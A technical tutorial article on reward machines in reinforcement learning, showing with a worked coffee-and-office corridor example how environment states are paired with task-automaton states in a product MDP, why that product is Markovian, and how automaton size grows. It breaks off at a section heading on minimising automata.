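# Combining environment state with a task automaton in reinforcement learning: the product construction and what it costs to learn

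## Why a task with an order needs memory

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. Standard algorithms assume that this reward depends only on the current state and action. Tasks with an order break that assumption. If a robot must fetch coffee and then go to an office, it should be rewarded for reaching the office only if it fetched the coffee first, but a robot that observes only its position cannot tell whether it did. The usual remedy is to pair the environment's state with the state of a small automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks progress through the task, and to run a standard algorithm on the pairs.

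### Decision processes and Q-learning

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩, where S and A are finite sets of environment states and actions. The function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) gives the reward for that transition. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. An environment state is what the agent observes of the world at one moment, without any record of task progress.

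Both p and r are Markovian, meaning they don't depend on anything that happened before the current step. A reward that does depend on earlier history is non-Markovian.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its quality is the expected discounted return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the rewards along the way. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the sixth step contributes 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so discounting favours short routes. The Q-value q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The Q-values of an optimal policy satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, in which the sum runs over all next states s′ and the maximum over all next actions a′:

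q\*(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max q\*(s′, a′) ]

An agent that had these values could act optimally by picking the action with the largest one. Tabular Q-learning estimates them without knowing p. The algorithm keeps a table with one entry per state and action, and after each step from s to s′ with reward r it moves one entry part of the way towards a new target:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

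The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. If s′ is terminal (the episode ends there), the target is r alone. To keep exploring, the agent commonly takes a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise. The estimates converge to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

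The maximum in the update refers to the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent takes it. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, which means it learns the value of a target policy from experience that another policy gathered. That other policy can be clumsy or even random, as long as it includes the actions the target policy would take, a condition that McGill University's *Lecture 20* calls coverage. Off-policy learning matters for ordered tasks because it lets an agent learn about one stage of a task from steps it took during another.

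### A corridor with coffee and an office

A small example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. Coffee is available in cell 0, the office is cell 4, and the agent starts in cell 2. The agent can move left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. When it reaches the office after fetching the coffee, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Reaching the office without coffee earns no reward and has no other effect. The environment state is the cell number.

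The best run visits cells 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it passes through cell 2 twice. The agent must go left on the first visit and right on the second. With γ = 0.9, and optimal behaviour after the first move, the values of the two moves in cell 2 are as follows.

| Situation in cell 2 | Value of moving left | Value of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Before the coffee | γ⁵ ≈ 0.59 | γ⁷ ≈ 0.48 |
| After the coffee | γ³ ≈ 0.73 | γ ≈ 0.90 |

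A table indexed by cells has room for only one of these rows. A deterministic policy that depends only on the cell has one fixed move per cell, so there are 32 such policies. If the policy moves right in cell 2, the agent never enters cell 1 to get the coffee, and if it moves left, the agent never enters cell 3 and so never gets to the office. All 32 policies therefore earn zero reward from the start cell.

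This could not happen in an MDP. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) recall in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* that an infinite-horizon MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. That guarantee does not apply to the corridor because its reward is non-Markovian, even though its movement is Markovian.

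Randomness helps a little. A policy that picks its direction by a fair coin toss in cells 1, 2 and 3 and turns back at either end will eventually deliver the coffee, but it takes 28 steps on average where six would do. At γ = 0.9 its expected return is about 0.15, against 0.59 for the best run. Q-learning on the cells alone does not solve the problem either. The move from cell 3 to cell 4 earns a reward of 1 on some visits and 0 on others, depending on whether the agent is carrying coffee. The table doesn't record this, so its estimate for that move depends on how often the agent happened to be carrying coffee.

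The policy could instead depend on the entire history. But *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) points out that a state space that stores complete trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon, even when one bit of history would be enough. In the corridor, that bit is whether the agent has fetched the coffee.

### Event labels and reward machines

Tracking the relevant part of history requires a vocabulary of events and a rule for updating a small memory when they occur. The vocabulary is a finite set P of propositions, here "coffee" and "office". A labelling function L maps each transition (s, a, s′) to the subset of P that holds on it, and these subsets are the event labels. In the corridor, L(1, left, 0) = {coffee} and L(3, right, 4) = {office}, while any move that ends in cell 1, 2 or 3 gets the empty set. Some papers, including *RM-VLM* (2026), attach labels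 to states instead of transitions. The two conventions agree here because the label depends only on the cell where the agent ends up.

The memory is a finite automaton. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) gives the textbook definition of a deterministic finite automaton, which consists of a finite alphabet of input symbols, a finite set of states, a start state, a transition function that maps each state and symbol to a next state, and a set of final states. The automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts it if the last symbol leaves the automaton in a final state. In a task automaton, the symbols are event labels, so a string records what happened at each step. The automaton's state, u, records progress through the task.

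A reward machine is a task automaton that also outputs the reward for each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of states, and u₀ in U is the start state.
- F is a set of terminal states, separate from U. The episode ends when the machine enters one of them.
- δᵤ is the transition function. It takes a state in U and an event label and returns the next state, in U or F.
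- δᵣ is the reward function. In a *simple* reward machine it takes a state and an event label and returns a number. In the general form it assigns to each state u a whole Markovian reward function over (s, a, s′), so that, for instance, the cost of a step could vary from cell to cell.

Simple machines are a special case of the general form, and they are enough for the corridor. Other papers use different variants. For example, *RM-VLM* defines the reward as a function of the old and new machine states, so two labels that cause the same state change must give the same reward.

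To draw the coffee machine, put three circles in a row. The left circle is u₀, in which the agent has no coffee. The middle one is u₁, in which it has coffee, and the right one is the terminal state t. An arrow from u₀ to u₁ carries the label "coffee" and the reward 0. An arrow from u₁ to t carries the label "office" and the reward 1. Both u₀ and u₁ have loops back to themselves, with reward 0, for all remaining labels. The same machine in tabular form, with each entry giving the next state and the reward:

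| Machine state | No event | {coffee} | {office} |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee) | u₀, 0 | u₁, 0 | u₀, 0 |
| u₁ (coffee) | u₁, 0 | u₁, 0 | t, 1 |

Strictly, the transition function also needs an entry for the label {coffee, office}. Any entry will do, because the coffee and the office are in different cells of the corridor, so that label never occurs.

Along the best run, the machine passes through u₀, u₀, u₁, u₁, u₁, u₁ and t. It is in u₀ on the first visit to cell 2 and u₁ on the second, so its state distinguishes two visits that have the same cell number. The reward is therefore Markovian over pairs of cell and machine state, though not over cells alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) similarly describes the machine as keeping enough memory to make the reward Markovian.

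The corridor machine is a simplified version of one that Toro Icarte and colleagues use in a two-dimensional office. The office also has decorations that break if the agent steps on them. Their machine therefore has an extra arrow from each non-terminal state to a terminal state. Breaking a decoration triggers this arrow, which gives no reward and ends the episode.

### Which rewards a finite machine can express

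A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues give an exact criterion for rewards that depend on history. A reward machine can express such a reward if history affects it only through which of finitely many classes the history belongs to, with each class described by a regular expression. A regular expression is a pattern built from single symbols by sequence, choice and unlimited repetition. For the corridor, the pattern is any number of steps without coffee, then a step with coffee, then any number of steps without the office, then a step with the office. The reward is 1 on the last step of a history that fits this pattern and 0 otherwise.

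The criterion relies on a standard theorem that regular expressions and deterministic finite automata describe the same sets of strings, the regular languages. Many tasks meet it. For example, a machine can reward an agent for getting coffee and mail in either order and then going to the office, for repeating a patrol forever, or for making a delivery without breaking anything on the way.

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot count without limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task in which the agent must observe A some number of times N, then B, then C exactly N times, where N varies between episodes and has no upper limit. Suppose a reward machine for this task had k states, and consider k + 1 runs that start with 1, 2, and so on up to k + 1 As. There are more runs than states, so two different counts, i and j,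 must leave the machine in the same state. From there, it responds identically to the same observations in both runs. If it rewards B and i Cs after i As, it also rewards B and i Cs after j As, which is wrong.

The objection depends on the count being unbounded. A task such as "deliver three coffees" needs only a few more states. Bester and colleagues themselves fix a maximum episode length, which caps every counter at that length times the largest increment. An ordinary reward machine could then, in principle, hold one state for each possible count, so the objection becomes about how many states it would need.

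Several groups have added memory so that they can express more tasks. Bester and colleagues attach counters to the machine. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, attach a stack, a list on which the machine reads and changes only the top. In their example, the agent must find a treasure in a maze and return by retracing its path. The machine pushes each move onto the stack on the way in and removes it when the agent makes the opposite move on the way out. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, use a monitor that can store values in variables, which may give it infinitely many states. In each case the policy must also depend on the contents of the extra memory, so the gain in expressiveness can make learning considerably harder.

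Reward machines have two further limits besides counting. An ordinary reward machine outputs fixed numbers, so it cannot represent a noisy reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* gives the example of a mining task in which the payment varies with the purity of the ore and with the market. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) states that reward machines also cannot express specifications over infinite sequences. A machine without terminal states can run forever, but it bases each reward on the finite history so far, and no finite history can settle whether a condition like "visit the office infinitely often" is met.

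### Where the idea comes from

The approach is about two decades older than the term "reward machine", and it began in planning, where the agent already knows the transition probabilities. Bacchus and colleagues observed in 1996 that designers often want to reward behaviour that extends over time. In their example, which was also about coffee, a delivery should earn a reward only if someone had asked for it. Designers could already track such history by adding variables to the state by hand, but finding a good set took considerable cleverness.

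They proposed writing the reward as a set of formulas in a temporal logic, which has operators for time, and attaching a value to each formula. The operators refer to the past ("previously", "at some time in the past", "since") because a reward should depend on what has already happened. An algorithm then labels each environment state with a formula that summarises the relevant history, producing a larger but equivalent MDP. An optimal policy for this MDP yields an optimal policy for the original problem. They also noted that a variant of the standard procedure for minimising finite automata would shrink the new MDP.

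Automata, at first marginal to the method, later became central to it. Brafman and colleagues compiled formulas directly into automata, using a logic over finite sequences that can express everything regular expressions can. Interest in non-Markovian rewards was growing quickly by then. According to *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020), most papers on the subject date from 2017 or later.

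A year after that, *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines and proposed that designers specify the machine directly, although they could still translate it from a logic. Bacchus and colleagues had used the added memory to turn the problem into one that existing planning methods could solve. The larger change in the 2018 paper was that it also gave the learning algorithm access to the machine's structure, so that the agent could use its knowledge of the task's stages to learn faster.

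## Building the product step by step

A product MDP is a decision process whose states are pairs (s, u), where s is an environment state and u is a state of the task automaton. Some papers call it the cross-product MDP. To build one, the designer does some preparation and adds a few lines of code to the training loop.

### The procedure

The designer does three things before training starts:

1. List the events. The set P should contain every event that can change the task's progress or its reward. In the corridor, these are "coffee" and "office".
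2. Write the labelling function L. In the corridor, it only has to check whether s′ is cell 0 or cell 4.
3. Write the machine. For each machine state and each label that can occur, the designer specifies the next machine state and the reward. The designer also marks the start state and the terminal states.

The program then runs the following loop in each episode:

4. Set s to the environment's start state and u to u₀.
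5. Choose an action a on the basis of both s and u.
6. Take the action and observe s′.
7. Compute the label σ = L(s, a, s′).
8. Look up the reward r = δᵣ(u, σ) and the next machine state u′ = δᵤ(u, σ). Both lookups use the old u.
9. Pass the step to the learning algorithm as a move from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with action a and reward r.
10. End the episode if s′ or u′ is terminal. Otherwise, set s to s′ and u to u′ and go back to step 5.

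Suppose the agent is in cell 1 without coffee, which is the pair (1, u₀), and moves left. It arrives in cell 0, so the label is {coffee}. The machine's table gives a reward of 0 and the next state u₁. The learning algorithm therefore receives a step from (1, u₀) to (0, u₁).

The agent does not need to see the labels, as long as it sees u. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It must serve exactly one drink and one snack to each person, and no alcohol to minors. The robot's features do not include people's ages or what they have already received. A separate component observes these, runs the automata, and passes their states and some extra reward to the robot.

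*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) replaces the labelling function with guards, which are logical formulas about the environment state, on the machine's arrows. The machine follows the arrow whose guard the current environment state satisfies, and no two guards on arrows from the same machine state may hold at once. The designer still has to define what counts as fetching coffee, but does so in the guards instead of in a separate function.

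### Tracking the machine instead of building the product

The environment supplies s′ and the machine supplies u′. Together they form the next state of the product, so the loop doesn't list the pairs in advance. De Giacomo and colleagues remark that the learner never carries out the transformation explicitly. It learns as if the underlying process were the product. A programmer can wrap an existing environment in a small piece of code that stores u, adds it to each observation and replaces the reward.

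A planner, by contrast, needs the pairs themselves because it computes a policy from known transition probabilities. Brafman and colleagues point out that it can generate them as it goes, starting from the initial pair and repeatedly adding the pairs reachable with one more action, so it never creates a pair that the agent could not reach.

### The formal definition

Toro Icarte and colleagues define the product for an MDP with transition function p, a labelling function L and a reward machine ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. Its states are S × (U ∪ F), so they include pairs with a terminal machine state. The actions and the discount factor stay the same. The transition probabilities and rewards are as follows, for a simple reward machine:

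| Current machine state | Probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) under action a | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| u in U | p(s′ \| s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise | δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)) |
| u in F | p(s′ \| s, a) if u′ = u, and 0 otherwise | 0 |

For a general-form machine, the reward in the first row is δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′), the value that the reward function of the current machine state u assigns to the transition.

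The second row only completes the definition. Once the machine reaches a terminal state, it stays there while the environment continues to change state, and every later reward is zero. A program instead stops the episode at that point, which gives the same return.

The zeros in the first row rule out any machine move that the label does not trigger, as *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. Suppose the corridor were slippery and a tenth of all moves went in the opposite direction. Moving left from (1, u₀) would then lead to (0, u₁) with probability 0.9 and to (2, u₀) with probability 0.1. The pairs (0, u₀) and (2, u₁) would have probability zero, because the agent always gets coffee when it enters cell 0 and cannot get coffee in cell 2. Exactly one u′ fits each s′, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

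### Why the pair is enough

The product is an MDP only if the next pair and the reward depend on nothing but the current pair and the action. To check this, let h be the whole history up to now, ending in environment state s. The machine starts in u₀ and each label in h determines its next move, so h also determines the current machine state u. If the agent now takes action a, the probability that the next pair is (s′, u′) is:

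Pr(s′, u′ | h, a)

= Pr(s′ | h, a) · Pr(u′ | h, a, s′)

= p(s′ | s, a) · Pr(u′ | h, a, s′)

= p(s′ | s, a) · [u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′))]

The first equality is the chain rule of probability. The second holds because the environment is Markovian, so s′ depends only on s and a. The third holds because s′ determines the label, and the label and u together determine the machine's next state. The square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

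The last line depends on the history only through s, u and a, and it matches the table above. The reward, δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)), depends only on the current pair, the action and the next environment state. The transitions and the reward are therefore Markovian over pairs.

Solving the product also solves the original task. An agent in the original environment can follow any product policy π(a | s, u) by tracking u. In both processes, the probability of a run is the probability of its start state multiplied by π(a | s, u) and p(s′ | s, a) at each step. Each run also earns the same rewards at the same times, so the policy has the same expected discounted return in both.

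No policy that sees the full history can do better than the best policy that sees only the pair. De Giacomo and colleagues state that the correspondence works in both directions, so every history-dependent policy for the original task has a counterpart in the product with the same return. The product is an MDP, so it has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, which here is the pair. That policy is therefore also optimal for the original problem, a theorem that Brafman and colleagues credit to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996).

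The 1996 work also gave a general test for whether an enlarged MDP is equivalent to the original process. It uses one map from environment states to enlarged states and another back. In the product, the first map pairs s with u₀ and the second drops u. The test has three conditions. Applying the first map and then the second must return the original state. From any enlarged state, each possible environment transition must have exactly one counterpart, with the same probability. Corresponding runs must earn the same reward. Brafman and colleagues prove that their version of the product passes this test. They use one automaton for each rewarded formula, so a product state consists of an environment state and the current state of every automaton. At each step, the agent receives the sum of the rewards for all formulas satisfied at that step.

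### What the argument assumes

The derivation relies on three assumptions about the task:

- The labels are computable from one transition. If "coffee" meant "has stood at the machine for three steps in a row", no function of (s, a, s′) could report it. The designer would have to move the counting into the machine.
- The agent knows u at every step. It does if it starts the machine in the right state and every label is correct.
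- The environment's dynamics do not depend on u. In the corridor, carrying coffee must not make the agent slower or more likely to slip.

Plain learning on the pairs can still work when the last assumption fails. If the chance of slipping depended on whether the agent had coffee, the transition probability would be p(s′ | s, u, a), which still depends only on the current pair and the action. The process over pairs would remain an MDP, though not the one in the table. Methods that reuse a step made in one machine state to learn about another do need this assumption. But if labels are wrong or u doesn't track the task correctly, the pair may no longer determine the expected reward.

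### The corridor's product

The corridor has five cells and the coffee machine has two non-terminal states, which gives ten non-terminal pairs. The agent starts in (2, u₀) and can reach eight of these pairs. It can never be in (0, u₀), because entering cell 0 gives it coffee and moves the machine to u₁. It also can never be in (4, u₁), because entering the office with coffee ends the episode in (4, t).

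Let the optimal value V(s, u) be the largest expected return from the pair (s, u). No move in the corridor is random, so the Bellman equation reduces to V(s, u) = max [r + γ · V(s′, u′)], where the maximum is over the two actions. The value of (4, t) is 0. Moving right from (3, u₁) earns 1 and ends the episode, so V(3, u₁) = 1. Each step further from the office multiplies the value by γ = 0.9, so V(0, u₁) = 0.9³ = 0.729. Moving left from (1, u₀) picks up the coffee and leads to (0, u₁), so it is worth 0.9 · 0.729 ≈ 0.656.

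| Pair | Best move | Next pair | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, u₁) | right | (4, t), reward 1 | 1 |
| (2, u₁) | right | (3, u₁) | 0.9 |
| (1, u₁) | right | (2, u₁) | 0.81 |
| (0, u₁) | right | (1, u₁) | 0.729 |
| (1, u₀) | left | (0, u₁) | 0.656 |
| (2, u₀) | left | (1, u₀) | 0.590 |
| (3, u₀) | left | (2, u₀) | 0.531 |
| (4, u₀) | left | (3, u₀) | 0.478 |

The best move in cells 1, 2 and 3 is left before the coffee and right after it.

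### Plain product learning

Plain product learning means running a standard algorithm on the pairs without using what the designer knows about the machine's structure. Toro Icarte and colleagues use tabular Q-learning this way as a baseline for their other methods. The table has one entry q(s, u, a) for each non-terminal pair and action, with arbitrary initial values. The corridor has 20 entries. After each step, the algorithm makes the ordinary Q-learning update, with the pairs (s, u) and (s′, u′) in place of s and s′. The target is r alone if either s′ or u′ is terminal.

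Suppose all entries start at zero, α is 0.5, and every episode follows the best run. In the first episode, only the last step changes the table, raising the entry for moving right in (3, u₁) from 0 to 0.5. In the second episode, the move from (2, u₁) to (3, u₁) has a target of 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45, so its entry rises to 0.225. The final step then raises the entry for (3, u₁) to 0.75. The reward information moves back one pair per episode and reaches the start pair in the sixth episode.

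When the agent moves from cell 3 to cell 4 without coffee, it updates the entry for (3, u₀) instead, and the reward is always 0. This removes the conflict that spoiled learning on cells alone.

Because the product is an MDP, the usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning applies, but it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every pair, not just in every cell. The agent must visit cell 3 both with and without coffee, and if it rarely finds the coffee, it will rarely update the entries for u₁. The agent never updates the two unreachable pairs, but this does not matter if it always starts in cell 2. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) defines the policy only on the pairs that the agent can reach.

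Toro Icarte and colleagues note that, by the same reasoning, any method that converges to an optimal policy in ordinary MDPs also does so in the product. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) likewise defines the product and then treats Q-learning as one of several methods that could solve it.

### When the machine reads a label

Papers differ on what a label describes, and someone who combines a definition from one paper with code from another can end up with a machine that responds one step late. In the convention used so far, L(s, a, s′) describes the whole transition, and the machine responds as soon as the agent arrives in s′. De Giacomo and colleagues have the automaton read the new state s′, which has the same effect in the corridor. Brafman and colleagues have it read the old state s. Under that convention, an agent arriving in cell 0 would be in (0, u₀),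 and the machine would move to u₁ only on the next action. The reward for the delivery would also come one action after the agent reached the office. All ten pairs would become reachable, and the value of the start pair would fall from 0.590 to 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531.

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) uses labels that depend on the current state and action but not on the next state. Such labels can represent an event like "pressed the button while at the door", but not "arrived at the door" if movement is random, because the same state and action can lead to different places. Movement is random in the paper's example of a robot doing laundry, which moves in the intended direction with probability 0.7. Bourel and colleagues mention labels that also depend on the next state, written (s, a, s′), as a possible extension.

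We also have to decide whether the machine reads the label of the start state. If an episode in the corridor began in cell 0, where the coffee is, the loop above would set the machine to u₀, because no transition has happened yet to produce a label. To get to u₁, the agent would have to move left into the wall, which keeps it in cell 0 and produces the label {coffee}. Shehab and colleagues avoid this by feeding the label of the start state to the machine before the first action. The episode would then begin in (0, u₁), with a value of 0.729 instead of 0.656.

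### Where the rewards go

A designer can attach rewards to the machine's transitions, which makes it a Mealy machine, or to its states, which makes it a Moore machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that simple reward machines are Mealy machines, apart from their terminal states. The general form is a Moore machine, except that it outputs reward functions instead of numbers.

For machines that output numbers, putting rewards on arrows instead of states can reduce the number of states needed. Suppose the corridor task never ends, and the agent earns 1 for each delivery and then has to fetch more coffee. Two states are enough if the arrow from u₁ back to u₀ carries a reward of 1 and all other arrows carry 0. If the agent instead received a fixed reward on entering each state, u₀ would have to give 1 after a delivery and 0 on every other step without coffee. The designer would therefore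 need a third state for "has just delivered", and the product would have 15 pairs instead of 10.

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), as in *RM-VLM*, the reward depends only on the old and new machine states. This works for the repeated delivery as long as delivering the coffee is the only way to get from u₁ back to u₀. If dropping the coffee also led back to u₀, the designer would again have to add a state.

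### Machines that move at random

In all the machines so far, the current machine state and the label determine the next machine state. *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021) introduces probabilistic reward machines, whose transition function τ maps a machine state and a label to a probability distribution over next machine states. In the paper's example, the coffee machine has a 10% chance of producing weak coffee, which the office rejects with a reward of 0. Stochastic reward machines, mentioned in the previous section, have deterministic transitions but random rewards.

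Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, give the probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) as p(s′ | s, a) · τ(u′ | u, L(s, a, s′)). The only change from the last line of the derivation above is that τ replaces the square bracket, and the probability still depends only on the current pair and the action. The expected reward of an action should therefore weight each possible outcome by both p and τ. The formula in their lemma omits τ, but their algorithm includes it.

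Adding weak coffee to the corridor requires one more machine state, w, from which the agent can never earn a reward. Moving left from (1, u₀) now leads to (0, u₁) with probability 0.9 and to (0, w) with probability 0.1. The value of (1, u₀) falls from 0.656 to 0.9 · (0.9 · 0.729 + 0.1 · 0) ≈ 0.590, and the value of the start pair falls to 0.531.

Random moves also make it harder to know u. With a deterministic machine, the agent can compute u′ from u and the label. With a probabilistic one, u and the label determine only the probability of each possible u′, so the agent has to observe u′ in some other way. In Lin and Zhang's example, a warehouse robot may have to wait because its item is not ready (a 20% chance) or because the delivery spot is occupied (a 10% chance). The robot can plausibly see which case it is in, but an agent that cannot taste the coffee may not be able to tell which state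 the machine is in. Lin and Zhang assume that the learner knows the machine, including its probabilities. Bourel and colleagues assume only that the learner observes the machine's current state, and their algorithm estimates the probabilities from experience.

### Feeding the machine state to a neural network

When the environment has very many states, or continuous ones such as positions and speeds, a table is impractical, but a neural network can estimate the Q-values instead. The product state still pairs the environment state, which may be continuous, with the machine state u, which takes only a few values. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses this pair as the learner's observation.

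The usual encoding of u is a one-hot vector, which has one entry per machine state, with a 1 for the current state and 0 everywhere else. For the coffee machine, u₀ becomes (1, 0) and u₁ becomes (0, 1). Using the state's number as a single input would be simpler, but it would impose an arbitrary order and arbitrary distances on the states.

The designer can also train a separate network for each machine state, which takes only s as input. The networks still depend on each other, because when a step moves the machine from u to u′, the target for the network of u uses the value that the network of u′ gives to s′. Toro Icarte and colleagues tried both designs in a simulated box of moving coloured balls, which the agent had to touch in a given order. The two performed comparably, but the single network needed three layers of 1,024 units, while each separate network had six layers of 64. The researchers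 still favour the single network because it is much easier to implement, since the programmer only has to add u to each stored step.

Some agents do not observe the full environment state. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) lets the labels depend on observations and gives the agent an error-free machine state alongside each observation. In that paper's setting, this makes the problem Markovian over pairs of observation and machine state, but the same is not true of every partially observed environment. For example, a machine state that records only whether the agent has coffee does not help the agent distinguish two rooms that look identical.

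## How large the product gets and how to keep it small

The number of pairs in a product is the number of environment states times the number of machine states, so each extra machine state adds a full copy of the environment. This growth is called the state-space blowup. It depends more on how freely the agent may order its subtasks than on how many subtasks there are.

### How the form of a task sets the number of states

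Suppose an agent has to collect ten different items on a grid of 100 cells, and the episode ends when it has them all. If the order is fixed, the machine only has to record how many items the agent has, from zero to nine, so it needs ten non-terminal states. If the agent may collect the items in any order, the machine must record which items it has, because an agent with three items could have any three. Ten items have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and every subset except the full one needs its own non-terminal state, so the machine needs 1,023.

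Tasks that combine several sequences fall in between. Suppose the agent has three errands, each with two steps in a fixed order, and may switch between errands at any time. Each errand is not started, half done or done, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 progress states. The task ends when all three errands are done, so 26 of these states are non-terminal.

| Task | Non-terminal machine states | Pairs on a 100-cell grid |
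|---|---|---|
| Six steps in a fixed order | 6 | 600 |
| Ten items in a fixed order | 10 | 1,000 |
| Three two-step errands, freely interleaved | 26 | 2,600 |
| Ten items in any order | 1,023 | 102,300 |

In general, k errands of n steps each need (n + 1)ᵏ − 1 non-terminal states. Collecting ten items in any order amounts to ten errands of one step each. Adding an errand can increase the count more than adding a step to every errand. Lengthening the three errands from two steps to three raises the count from 26 to 63, while adding a fourth two-step errand raises it to 80.

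The machines in published examples are usually much smaller. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' office tasks, the agent must bring coffee and mail to the office, fetching them in either order. The machine for this task has four non-terminal states, one each for holding neither item, only coffee, only mail, and both. It would need three if the order were fixed.

### From a formula to an automaton

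A designer can also write the task as a formula and let a program build the automaton. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, Camacho and colleagues (2019) argued that programs can translate many specification languages into reward machines. A common choice is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, where a trace is a sequence of event labels. Its basic operators are X φ ("φ holds at the next step") and φ U ψ ("φ holds until ψ does"), which can be used to define F φ ("φ holds now or at some later step"). The corridor task is written F(coffee ∧ F office).

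The translation first produces a nondeterministic automaton, in which a state can have several next states for the same label. The automaton accepts a sequence if at least one path for that sequence ends in a final state. In the algorithm that Brafman and colleagues use, each state is a set of subformulas that the rest of the sequence still has to satisfy. The corridor task has three states: W (the whole formula remains), O (only "F office" remains) and D (nothing remains). When the agent gets coffee in W, the automaton may move to O or stay in W, which requires another coffee later. When the agent reaches the office in O, the automaton may move to D or stay in O.

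The program then makes the automaton deterministic using the subset construction. Each new state is the set of old states that the automaton could be in. The start state is {W}, coffee leads to {W, O}, and the office then leads to {W, O, D}, which is final because it contains D. Three states have eight subsets, but only these three are reachable. They correspond to u₀, u₁ and t in the coffee machine.

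The number of subformulas grows in proportion to the length n of the formula, so in the worst case the nondeterministic automaton has exponentially many states. Making it deterministic with the subset construction can add a second exponential, giving a size on the order of 2^(2ⁿ). *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) gives the same growth rates for both automata.

A short formula can reach this size if it forces the automaton to remember a set of patterns. Suppose every room has a sign made of n lights, and the agent must finish in a room whose sign matches one it saw earlier. Let pᵢ mean that light i is on, and let "last" hold only at the final step. The formula is:

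F(¬last ∧ (p₁ ↔ F(last ∧ p₁)) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ↔ F(last ∧ pₙ)))

The formula has one clause per light, so its length grows in proportion to the number of lights, n. But the automaton's state has to record every sign the agent has seen, because any of them could appear again. There are 2ⁿ possible signs and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) sets of signs. Three lights give 256 sets, four give 65,536, and five give more than four billion. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) proves a lower bound of the same form for a family of formulas about infinite sequences.

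### Why past-time formulas have a lower worst case

Formulas that refer only to the past, like those Bacchus and colleagues used in 1996, need an automaton with at most 2ᵐ states, where m is the number of subformulas. Whether such a formula is true now depends only on the current label and on which of its subformulas were true one step ago, so the automaton can store one bit per subformula. For example, "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true at the previous step. An automaton for a formula about the future may have to keep track of many possible ways of satisfying it.

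Rewriting a task in the past tense does not shrink its smallest automaton, though, because both formulas describe the same sequences. In the sign task, a past-time formula cannot compare an earlier sign with the current one light by light. It can include a clause for each possible sign, true when that sign is showing now and also showed before, but that takes 2ⁿ clauses. No past-time formula for this task can be much shorter, since a short one would give a smaller automaton than the task allows. The lower worst case helps only when the task also has a short past-time description, as the corridor task does, where the agent must be at the office now and have got coffee earlier.

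### The worst case and the sizes seen in practice

Brafman and colleagues write that the automata are quite small in practice, but give no figures. Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence in *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis*, a study of programs that compute a winning strategy from an LTLf formula. They cite earlier evidence that the doubly exponential growth tends not to occur in practice. They also compared the smallest automata for their formulas with those for the same formulas reversed in time, which can grow only singly exponentially, using 1,000 random conjunctions and several families of two-player games. The time-reversed automata were often about as large or larger.

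These results show that the worst case is a poor predictor of automaton size, but they don't show that translation takes little computation. Zhu and colleagues also report that building the automaton is the bottleneck in their application. The small machines in reinforcement learning papers are weak evidence that machines are usually small, because researchers choose tasks they can draw and solve. A designer can get a better estimate by counting what the agent must remember. For example, a task with ten unordered items needs 1,023 states, even when the designer doesn't start from a formula.

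### Minimising the automaton

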